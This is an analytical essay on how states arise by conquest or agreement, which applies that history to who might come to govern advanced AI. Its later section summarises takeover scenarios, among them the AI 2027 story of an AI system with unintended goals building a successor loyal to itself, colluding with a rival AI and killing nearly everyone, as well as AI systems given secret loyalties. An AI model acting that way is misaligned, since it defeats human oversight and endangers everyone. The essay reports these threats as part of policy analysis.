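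This reply doesn't explain why a bandit would start in a dry place when he could tax farmers along the new river without digging canals. But the main test rests on a single river shift and five new states, and some of the evidence that lineages ran the canals themselves comes from Lagash and Ur, centuries later. The study makes it likely that the need for canals prompted these states, but it doesn't establish whether the lineages agreed to them freely or the strongest lineage imposed them. Allen and colleagues also acknowledge historians' findings that assemblies disappeared and slavery became more important from about 2000 BCE, so even a state that began by agreement could become predatory later.

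### Free communities among lords

Konrad and Skaperdas (2010), in *The market for protection and the origin of the state*, examined whether a self-governing community could survive beside lords who live on tribute. Their model starts from the same anarchy as the example of 500 farmers and 500 bandits, in which everyone ends up with a quarter of a unit. But the farmers in this model can also contribute to a shared patrol, which protects crops better than the same effort spent standing guard alone.

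With these formulas, each farmer would get 0.39 if everyone contributed the amount that is best for the group. But in a community of ten, each farmer receives only a tenth of the benefit of his own contribution, so they all contribute very little and each ends up with about 0.27.

Now two lords rule the surrounding land and keep one warrior for every two peasants. The community has to match them to stay independent, which takes half of everyone's effort. Each citizen then gets about 0.07, while a lord's peasant still gets 0.25. Even if the citizens shared the patrol in the way best for all of them, each would get only 0.14. The lords support their warriors with tribute that the peasants could not have kept anyway, so the arms race reduces the lords' income rather than the peasants'. Citizens who govern themselves bear the whole burden. With four lords, war would take three-quarters of the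 citizens' effort.

Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which self-government survived beside lords, but they mention the city-states of ancient Greece and late medieval Italy as possible exceptions. Their example gives defenders no help from the terrain. If mountains halved the effort needed for war, and the citizens shared the patrol in the best way, each would get 0.25, the same as a lord's peasant. Self-government should therefore be easier to find where the terrain helps the defenders and citizens can make one another contribute.

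### Federations and their enemies

Mountains helped protect the Swiss, as water helped protect the Dutch. Around 1291 the Alpine valleys of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden promised to help one another against attackers, and by 1513 their confederation had thirteen members. It had no permanent treasury or standing army, and the delegates to its assembly voted as their home governments instructed. In 1460 its members took the Thurgau from the Habsburgs and, rather than admitting it as an equal member, ruled it as a subject territory for more than three centuries. Switzerland became a federal state only in 1848, after most of the cantons had defeated a separate league of seven Catholic cantons in a short civil war.

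The Dutch provinces united during a revolt against Philip II of Spain. In the Union of Utrecht of 1579, they promised to defend one another as if they were a single province. Each kept its own laws, and decisions on war, peace and new taxes required unanimity. The republic lasted until 1795, although any province could in principle block such decisions.

It helped that one province, Holland, paid more than half of the common budget. Suppose an army costs 100 and prevents losses of 300 that would fall on the provinces in proportion to their wealth. A province with 58 percent of the wealth would save 174, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole army. Seven equally rich provinces would each save only about 43, so none would pay for the army alone.

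The United States began as a weaker union under the Articles of Confederation. Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. In 1781 it proposed a 5 percent duty on imports, which needed the consent of all thirteen states, and Rhode Island refused. The 1787 constitution did not require unanimous consent. It would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. Rhode Island did not ratify until 1790, shortly after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

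The founding of the United States is probably the best counterexample to Olson's claim. The 1790 census counted 3.9 million people, who got their common government through a vote of elected conventions rather than through one state's conquest of the others. But thirteen governments already taxed their people and kept the peace, on land that settlers had largely taken from its earlier inhabitants. Nearly 700,000 of the people counted were slaves, who had no say. The American case therefore shows that a large population can obtain a new government, and a common defence, through its representatives, but not how it could first obtain order without any government to represent it.

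The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that a federation is a bargain between two groups of politicians. Those who propose it want more territory but cannot take it by force, or would rather not. Those who accept it give up some independence because they fear a foreign enemy or hope to benefit from a stronger army. Riker believed that both conditions had been present in every federation formed since 1787, when the Americans had British territory to the north and Spanish territory to the south and west. Older cases also fit, since the Swiss feared the Habsburgs and the Dutch were fighting Spain. If Riker was right, these agreements were partly products of war, because the danger of conquest gave the members a reason to sign.

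Riker's claim is difficult to test. Almost all governments have enemies, so anyone who looks for a threat behind a federation will usually find one. A threat is not enough to produce a federation, since the Italian states did not federate after France invaded in 1494. It is not always necessary either, since Belgium became a federation in 1993 without a military threat. Belgium, however, divided power within an existing state rather than uniting several.

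In Germany, force and bargaining were harder to separate. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, it annexed Hanover and several smaller states. It then formed a confederation with the other northern states, whose rulers had just seen that Prussia could annex them too. The southern states negotiated their entry in November 1870, while German armies were fighting in France. Bavaria kept its own railways, its postal service and the peacetime command of its army. To help secure Bavaria's agreement, the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, also made secret payments to its king out of money confiscated from the king of Hanover.

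Prussia had about three-fifths of the new empire's population but took only 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council. It gave up little power, because 14 votes were enough to block any change to the constitution. The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt argues that Prussia also showed restraint because the other German states already had working parliaments and tax offices, so it could leave much of the governing to them. Piedmont, which had unified Italy a decade earlier, found much weaker governments in the south and ruled the south from the centre.

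### Sharing power after a stalemate

Federation suits groups that live in separate territories. Olson considered what happens when rival groups live among one another. Ruling alone is so profitable that anyone who overthrows an autocrat has reason to take his place. Olson argued that this can be avoided only if power is spread so evenly that no leader can defeat all the others. Even then, each leader might carve out a small territory and rule it as an autocrat. He cannot do so if his followers live side by side with everyone else's, or if so small a territory could not defend itself. The leaders must then either share power or fight wars that none of them can win.

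Once they share power, the leaders have reasons to keep sharing it. Each can support elections, because his group can join with others to stop any one group from dominating permanently. Each also wants independent judges, because members of his group gain from contracts with outsiders and need someone impartial to enforce them.

Olson's example is England in 1689. No side had won a lasting victory in the civil wars of the 1640s, and the main Protestant factions were about evenly matched. The restored Stuart kings then made so many mistakes that almost all of these factions united against them. None of the victors could impose its will on the rest, and none wanted to let the new monarchs, William and Mary, rule alone. The best each could get was a Parliament that included them all, with a Bill of Rights and an independent judiciary to protect each from the others.

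The English case does not fit this account neatly, because William had landed with a Dutch army, so the factions did not settle the matter entirely among themselves. The settlement also excluded Catholics. In Ireland, William's army fought until 1691, and the Protestant minority then governed without the Catholic majority. Protestants and Catholics lived among one another there too, but one side had an army from outside. Olson's theory can account for this, since there was no stalemate. But the Irish case also means that a stalemate may last only until outsiders intervene.

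### Authority above states

Atomic weapons raised the question of whether states could agree to put an authority above themselves. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a United Nations commission, proposed an international body that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous enough to lead to a bomb, from the uranium mines onward, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterward. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

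In 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that, before this monopoly ended, the United States and its allies should form an international government with sole control of the weapons and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet government to give in.

One simple calculation shows why both ideas fail. Two powers are dividing something worth 100. The first has a 90 percent chance of winning a war today, but the war would destroy half the value, so it expects to get 45 by fighting. In a few years the second power will be just as strong, and they will probably divide the 100 equally. The second power has no reason to accept less than 50 now unless it believes that the first will attack. But the first would get only 45 by attacking and can expect 50 by waiting, so its threats are not credible.

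The situation in 1946 was roughly similar. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to stop and let inspectors in while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet leaders also expected America's friends to dominate the new authority. They could hope for better terms later, and they tested their first bomb in August 1949.

In mid-1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had only about nine and was rapidly sending its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Bombing Soviet cities would not have put American inspectors in Soviet laboratories, so to enforce Russell's plan the United States might have had to occupy and govern the Soviet Union. It lacked the means to do that, and few Americans wanted to attack a recent ally.

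The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state will form through recognition rather than conquest. In his account, people and groups fight to make others accept them as equals, and as weapons become more destructive, even strong states find it too dangerous to refuse them recognition. States first accept one another's independence, then learn to settle disputes peacefully, then defend one another against aggressors, and finally accept a common authority over organized force. Wendt thought that a world empire founded by conquest would not last, because its subjects would go on struggling for recognition. He guessed that a world state would take one or two centuries to form.

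The desire for recognition can also divide states. Most colonies that wanted equal standing in the twentieth century got it by leaving an empire. The struggle for recognition might therefore end with many states that accept one another. Wendt thought this would be unstable, because each state could still withdraw its recognition. That gives weak states a reason to want a common authority, but much less reason to a state strong enough to feel safe without one.

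### What makes agreement easier

Agreement is easier among a few parties, especially if it has to be unanimous. If each of three governments has a 95 percent chance of signing, independently of the others, the chance that all three sign is about 86 percent. For thirteen governments it is 51 percent. But if nine of the thirteen are enough, as they were for the American constitution, success is almost certain. Dropping unanimity works only if the agreement is worth having without the governments that refuse, which would not have been true of an atomic authority without the Soviet Union.

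Agreement is also easier when no side is clearly going to win a war. A likely winner may still prefer a bargain to a war, as Prussia did with Bavaria, but it can demand terms close to what it would get by fighting. The weaker side may refuse to sign if it expects to catch up. A shared threat makes agreement more valuable to everyone, unless one of them would do better by siding with the enemy.

Finally, each party has to be able to check whether the others are complying. If keeping an agreement is worth 100 to a government, cheating undetected is worth 150 and getting caught is worth nothing, the government does better on average by cheating whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. The American officials and scientists whose report led to the Baruch Plan doubted that inspectors could reliably distinguish a peaceful atomic programme from the early stages of a military one.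 They therefore wanted an international authority to run all the dangerous plants, so that any such plant in national hands would be an obvious violation.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made a more modest agreement that was easier to check, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could largely detect such tests from outside one another's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Cuban missile crisis had alarmed all three governments the year before, and none could expect to win a nuclear war without unbearable losses. Under the treaty, each monitored the others with its own instruments and could withdraw at three months' notice, and they created no authority to enforce it.

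## Whether an authority over AI would come from a race or from agreement

The governments that signed the test ban in 1963 owned their bombs, but private companies build most advanced AI, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. An AI authority, meaning any body able to enforce rules on everyone who builds or runs advanced AI, could therefore begin in a company as well as in a government, though it might never appear at all.

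| Outcome | Who would enforce rules on AI | Parallel in the history of states |
|---|---|---|
| A race winner | A state, company, faction or AI system whose lead in AI lets it impose terms on all the others | Qin's conquest of its rivals |
| A treaty | A body that governments create by agreement | The American constitution of 1787 |
| Existing governments | Each government, over the developers in its own territory | Kings who disarmed their nobles |
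| No authority | Nobody | The independent villages of the Amazon |

One outcome can lead to another. A government that takes control of its own AI companies may then win a race against other governments. States may also sign a treaty because one of them looks likely to win, much as the southern German states came to terms with Prussia.

### How a race could produce a ruler

The idea that a race in AI could end in world rule owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether anyone gets one depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days, the leader will finish before the others begin, but if it takes decades, several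 projects will go through it together. Bostrom thought that leaders in earlier technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead, so if the transition takes about that long, either outcome is possible.

A leading country might not have to fight. The essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, examines whether the leader could leave other countries behind economically. One of its arguments depends on growth that keeps speeding up. If AI can do human work, an economy can add workers by building chips and robots, and a larger economy can build them faster. A country that stays the same number of months behind will then produce a shrinking fraction of the leader's output.

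Suppose the leader's output starts at 1 and first doubles after 48 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The follower goes through the same growth 12 months later.

| Month | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 72 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 84 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 90 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 times |
| 93 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 times |

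If every doubling took 48 months, the leader would always have 1.2 times its rival's output. If output were all that counted in a war, and strength were as decisive as in the earlier examples with m = 4, the leader would win two wars in three. If instead the first doubling took 48 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the leader would win more than 99 percent of wars by month 93.

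But the doubling times in this example add up to 96 months, so output would be infinite by then. Something has to stop the acceleration first, perhaps a shortage of electricity or ore, and the leader's final advantage depends on how late it stops. That advantage also depends on trade. A Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from a Dutch company. Taiwan and the Netherlands would share in the leader's growth unless the leader found a way to stop paying them well.

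Spies and leaks could also help followers. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader of the forum LessWrong argues that spies and leaks would matter much less once AI systems did the research, since no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But countries that saw it pulling ahead would have good reason to do both.

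A faction within one country could also use AI to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies. They point out that today even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. Hume's bold man at the head of an army was safe only while his soldiers did not know what the others thought. A ruler whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants would not have to worry about what those people thought.

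Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A leader could build an AI workforce loyal only to him. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that were hard to detect, and the army or the government might then come to depend on those systems. A few people could have sole access to AI better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

Soldiers can refuse to join a coup until machines can replace them, so the danger depends on more than software. A successful coup would also give the plotters control of only one country. They would win the race only if that country, or the AI they had captured, was already far ahead of its rivals. But a faction in the leading country could take over a working army and tax system, which is much easier than building its own.

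The best-known story in which an AI system itself wins is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. In the race ending, one of two, a fictional American company has a Chinese rival close behind, so it keeps using a powerful AI system despite signs that the system's goals are not what its developers intended. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. The American and Chinese governments then give their AI systems factories and robots for an arms race. The two systems agree to build a joint successor, which both governments expect to enforce a peace treaty but which later kills nearly everyone.

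This race ends with an agreement between AI systems. Governments welcome it, but their people have no real part in it. Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) treats the scenario as a plausible warning rather than something inevitable. That seems right, because the scenario needs many things to happen in order, and its detail makes it feel more likely than it is. But it identifies a real weakness in any treaty that relies on AI systems to enforce it, since the parties would have to know what those systems were trying to do.

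### Where the comparison with conquest breaks down

Conquest reduced many states to a few in places where winners absorbed losers, the stronger side usually won, and losers had nowhere to go. An AI race only partly meets these conditions.

A king who conquered a province took its harvest from the loser. An AI company that overtakes a rival doesn't acquire the rival's chips or engineers, but its lead can still compound because it can use its best model to help build the next one. A thief who copies that model wipes out much of the company's lead, even though the company still has the original. Rivals can also learn from published research or train their own models on the leader's answers.

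Leads have been short so far. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The gap in hardware may be much wider. The most advanced Nvidia chip China is allowed to buy is a second-tier model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent speaks for the government that imposes the export limits, so his estimate is not neutral. But Chinese organizations employ about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*.

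If Chinese models are less than a year behind despite weaker chips, then computing capacity has not been decisive so far. It could become decisive once AI systems do most of the research, because a country that stole the leader's model but had a tenth as many chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers.

Even a large lead in AI would not remove rivals' nuclear weapons. A race winner that wanted to dictate terms to Russia or China would have to stop them from firing back. Suppose an enemy has ten missile submarines, and the leader has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. There is about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives to destroy several cities. If the leader's chance of disabling each submarine rises to 99 percent, the chance that at least one survives is still about 10 percent. Few governments would take that risk unless their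 own survival were at stake.

The calculation would change if a single cyberattack could disable every submarine at once, since the leader would then need only one success. But the leader would still have to be sure the attack would work, without being able to rehearse it on the real target. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong obstacle to conquest by AI, but perhaps not a permanent one. It protects a country much less against being outgrown, because no country is likely to start a nuclear war over another's growth rate.

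The third condition is the hardest to judge. Nobody can move beyond the reach of a power that rules the whole world, so in one sense every country is as enclosed as Carneiro's valleys in Peru. But the losers of an AI race may not need to move. An engineer can join another company, and a country can keep running its own models on its own chips. Chips correspond to the scarce farmland in Carneiro's valleys, and losers can hold out as long as they can buy or make them. American export controls are meant to deny China that option.

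On present evidence, a single winner is possible, but only with something earlier technology races lacked, such as an acceleration fast enough to turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. That possibility is enough to make governments act as if the race matters. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing nations pulled away from the rest, and describes the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

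### Why rivals might settle for a stalemate

Rivals of a leading state have usually tried to combine against it, and they may find an AI project easier to stop than an army. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the great powers.

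The threat of sabotage is credible if the rival would expect to lose less by carrying it out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it. Sabotage would work half the time, and the rival would lose 20 from retaliation and other consequences. If the rival thinks the project has a 30 percent chance of leading to domination, sabotage prevents an average loss of 15, less than the 20 it would lose. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the rival puts the chance above 40 percent.

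The rival therefore has to know how far the project has got. A nuclear attack is obvious, but an AI company may improve its methods without building anything that a satellite can see. The chance of domination could rise from 30 to 90 percent before the rival noticed. A rival that fears this may strike too early, at a project that would never have led to domination. Both sides could therefore gain from letting each other see more. The stalemate could become the start of an agreement on inspections, or it could just as easily lead to war if neither side allows them.

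Agreement should also be easier because there are so few parties. Olson thought that small groups could often provide a public good by bargaining, and a handful of companies and two governments now matter most in AI. Suppose there are five companies of equal size, and the damage from accidents falls only on them and is shared equally. Each company that slowed down would lose 10 and prevent an expected 30 of damage. A company that slowed down alone would save itself just 6, so it would not do it. If all five slowed down, each would save 30 at a cost of 10, so they would have good reason to sign a contract.

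Most of the damage from a serious accident, however, would fall on people who own no share of any AI company. If the five companies together bore only a tenth of it, an agreement that cost each company 10 would save it only 3. They would not sign, even though the agreement would be worth far more to the world than it cost. Having few parties helps only if they have a large enough stake, which Olson calls an encompassing interest. Governments come closer to having one than companies do, because their own citizens would suffer, but the United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's people.

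Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more dangerous AI while keeping today's safe applications. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Smaller training runs, down to a hundredth of the limit, would need monitoring.

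Much of the draft concerns checks on compliance, because the members would not trust each other. Members would have to move all but small groups of AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor how the chips were used. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is practical because so few factories can make them. Members could investigate suspicious sites, and the draft protects people who report violations. Members could impose sanctions on a country that kept building dangerous AI and, as a last resort, use sabotage or armed force against it.

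Large data centres are easier to find than a laboratory because they use as much electricity as a town. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a developer could build within the limit a system that would once have needed nine times the limit. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training. Restrictions on research are much harder to enforce, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily tell what a group of mathematicians is working on.

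Like the Baruch Plan, the draft would need the consent of the country that is behind. The country that is ahead may also refuse if it expects to win soon. But if neither government is confident of winning, or of controlling the AI that would let it win, both have a reason to sign.

### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece 2026). OpenAI also said that the world would at some point need to pace AI development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

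In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back.

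Any agreement among the companies to slow down could break antitrust law, because a few firms that agree to improve their products more slowly look much like a cartel. Cartels are also easier to form when there are few firms. A government could avoid the problem by imposing the slowdown itself.

At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord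 binding.

Until it does, the accord has the weakness of the old city leagues, which could do little to punish a member that broke its word. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this objection to Amodei's plan to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

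In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, or its training and use inside the company developing it. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model that was much more capable than earlier ones to improve later models. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Meanwhile, Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period.

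In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to estimate what these steps would achieve.

| Step | Median delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
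| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI accelerates | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and considers the figures for the longer waiting period highly uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay adds very little safety, but it also reduces Anthropic's lead very little. These figures forecast how fast AI will improve, and don't estimate the odds that one developer will come to rule the others.

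The American government could do more than any company. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already make American companies slow down, with little time to prepare. Lifland agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Given the state of risk assessment science, he expects disputes over which models are dangerous, but he prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh the risks to the public themselves.

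National law is probably the easiest route to authority over AI, because governments already have courts, police and taxes. But an American law would not bind a Chinese company, and each government has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly while the other country's are close behind.

After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what either side may build.

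In November Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, since a general can approve a machine's plan without reading it. In the same week the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead.

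These agreements require much less than the test ban did, and the people who most want a treaty disagree about how to get one. In July, Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Lifland believes making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause first to show that it is serious, then negotiate. Amodei supports coordination with China on safety but wants to keep the export controls and the lead.

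The difference depends partly on what persuades a rival to sign. A pause might convince China that the United States would keep a bargain, or it might let China catch up and ask for more. Export controls make China more likely to lose the race, which gives it a reason to settle, but they also give it a reason to build its own chips and wait. If negotiations fail, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

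## What an AI authority would provide to the people under it

A treaty limiting what AI the American and Chinese governments could build would not oblige either to look after the people it rules. In the theories of Tilly and Olson, rulers provide order mainly because they need their subjects, who grow the food, pay the taxes and fill the army. If machines did most of the work and the fighting, a ruler would need his subjects much less and would lose some of his reasons to protect them.

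### Subjects who cost more than they pay

In the worked example of the stationary bandit, national income was Y = 80(1 − t)√G, where t is the tax rate and G is spending on public goods. The autocrat took half of all income, spent 100 on public goods and had 100 left, and his subjects kept 200. Now suppose that machines do most jobs so cheaply that people earn only a fifth as much from the same public goods:

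Y = 16(1 − t)√G

The ruler's best tax rate is still one-half, but it now brings in 4√G instead of 20√G. His surplus, 4√G − G, is largest when G = 4. His subjects then earn 16 and keep 8, and he nets 4. The fall in their productivity to a fifth of its former level has reduced what they keep to a twenty-fifth, because the ruler has also cut the public goods that helped them produce.

If governing these people costs a fixed 5, for guards and tax collectors, the ruler loses 1. He would hardly have noticed such a cost before. Now he gains by leaving them ungoverned, or by driving them off any land he can use.

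These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the function. With a fourth root instead of a square root, the same loss of productivity would cut public goods to about 12 percent of their former level rather than 4 percent. The function also assumes that people produce nothing without the ruler's help, but people he ignored could still farm and trade with one another if he left them some land.

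The machines may also need public goods. Suppose the ruler owns the machines and earns more from them when he provides more of the same public goods that people use.

| Case | Public goods | People keep | Ruler nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as productive as before, no machines | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| People a fifth as productive, machines share no public goods with them | 4 | 8 | 4, plus any machine income |
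| People a fifth as productive, machines earn 16√G | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| People a fifth as productive, machines earn 96√G | 2,500 | 200 | 2,500 |

In the last row, people are as well off as they were before the machines came, but the ruler is twenty-five times richer.

This kind of protection covers only what people and machines both need. A data centre needs peace, electricity and dry ground, and a ruler who prevents wars and floods for its sake also protects its neighbours. But a data centre has no use for schools or clinics. Medellín's gangs keep their streets quiet to protect their drug trade but build almost nothing for residents. An authority that lived off machines might likewise keep people safe but provide them with little else.

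### What oil does to governments

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a natural resource such as oil rather than from its subjects' work. They think that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government that lives on oil only has to get the oil to the port, so it has less reason to build schools than a government that lives on taxes, which collects more from skilled citizens.

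Drago and Laine expect AI to make governments everywhere less dependent on their people, as oil does in some countries. They suggest that a sign of this would be the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A government that relied on AI companies as heavily as these countries rely on oil would have much less financial reason to educate anyone. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a worse effect than oil, because oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries, and because even an oil state needs people to run its army and offices.

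Countries with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. Comparing the countries over these dates is unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which had little oil income before the 1990s, but the late start doesn't explain why its public services remained so poor afterwards.

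Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provided welfare to placate their people where they faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, took power in 1970 during a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that this would help people under a ruler with advanced AI. Such a ruler could withdraw the welfare once the threat had passed, and could use surveillance and armed drones to prevent it from returning.

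Norway is the usual counterexample, with an oil fund that holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, but it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Scholars also dispute how far oil harms democracy. In a review of the research, Debs notes that Australia and Canada are rich in resources, and that some people credit oil with keeping Venezuela democratic for so long. He describes Thad Dunning's explanation that oil has two opposite effects. Oil makes power more valuable, so rulers try harder to keep it. But voters who can get benefits from oil money have less reason to tax the rich, so the rich have less reason to resist democracy. Using data from 1960 to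 2001, Dunning found that the first effect grows with oil's share of national income and the second grows with inequality.

An AI economy could have both a dominant source of income and great inequality, but Dunning's second effect also depends on the government owning the oil. Private companies own most advanced AI, so voters who wanted a share of the income would have to tax some of the richest people in the country. That would give the rich more reason to resist democracy.

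Norway's experience is therefore encouraging about democracies that receive a windfall, but it's a limited guide to AI because oil money can only pay workers such as police officers, not replace them. However much oil it sold, the Norwegian government still needed Norwegians to staff its courts, army and oil platforms.

### Rulers who need nobody's help

Tilly thought European rulers made concessions because they depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Beyond a small city-state, he wrote, no monarch could govern with armed force alone, or afford enough officials to reach every subject. Until the French Revolution, every European government relied on local magnates such as landlords and justices of the peace. The bargains that rulers struck left them vulnerable to "withdrawals of credit, services, and expertise". An AI system can't withhold its work unless someone has designed it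 to, and a ruler could run as many AI officials as his chips allowed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds on this part of Tilly's work. It argues that citizens influence a state partly by voting and partly because the state can't function without them. AI could end this dependence in three ways. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on people's wages. Machines could replace soldiers and police, who can disobey an order or stand aside while a government falls. And AI systems could draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to follow.

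An AI authority could arise without anyone planning it. A government that keeps people in its army and offices may fall behind one that replaces them with AI, so each government has a reason to do the same. The results might look good for a long time, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections could continue while politicians relied more and more on AI advice that neither they nor the voters could check.

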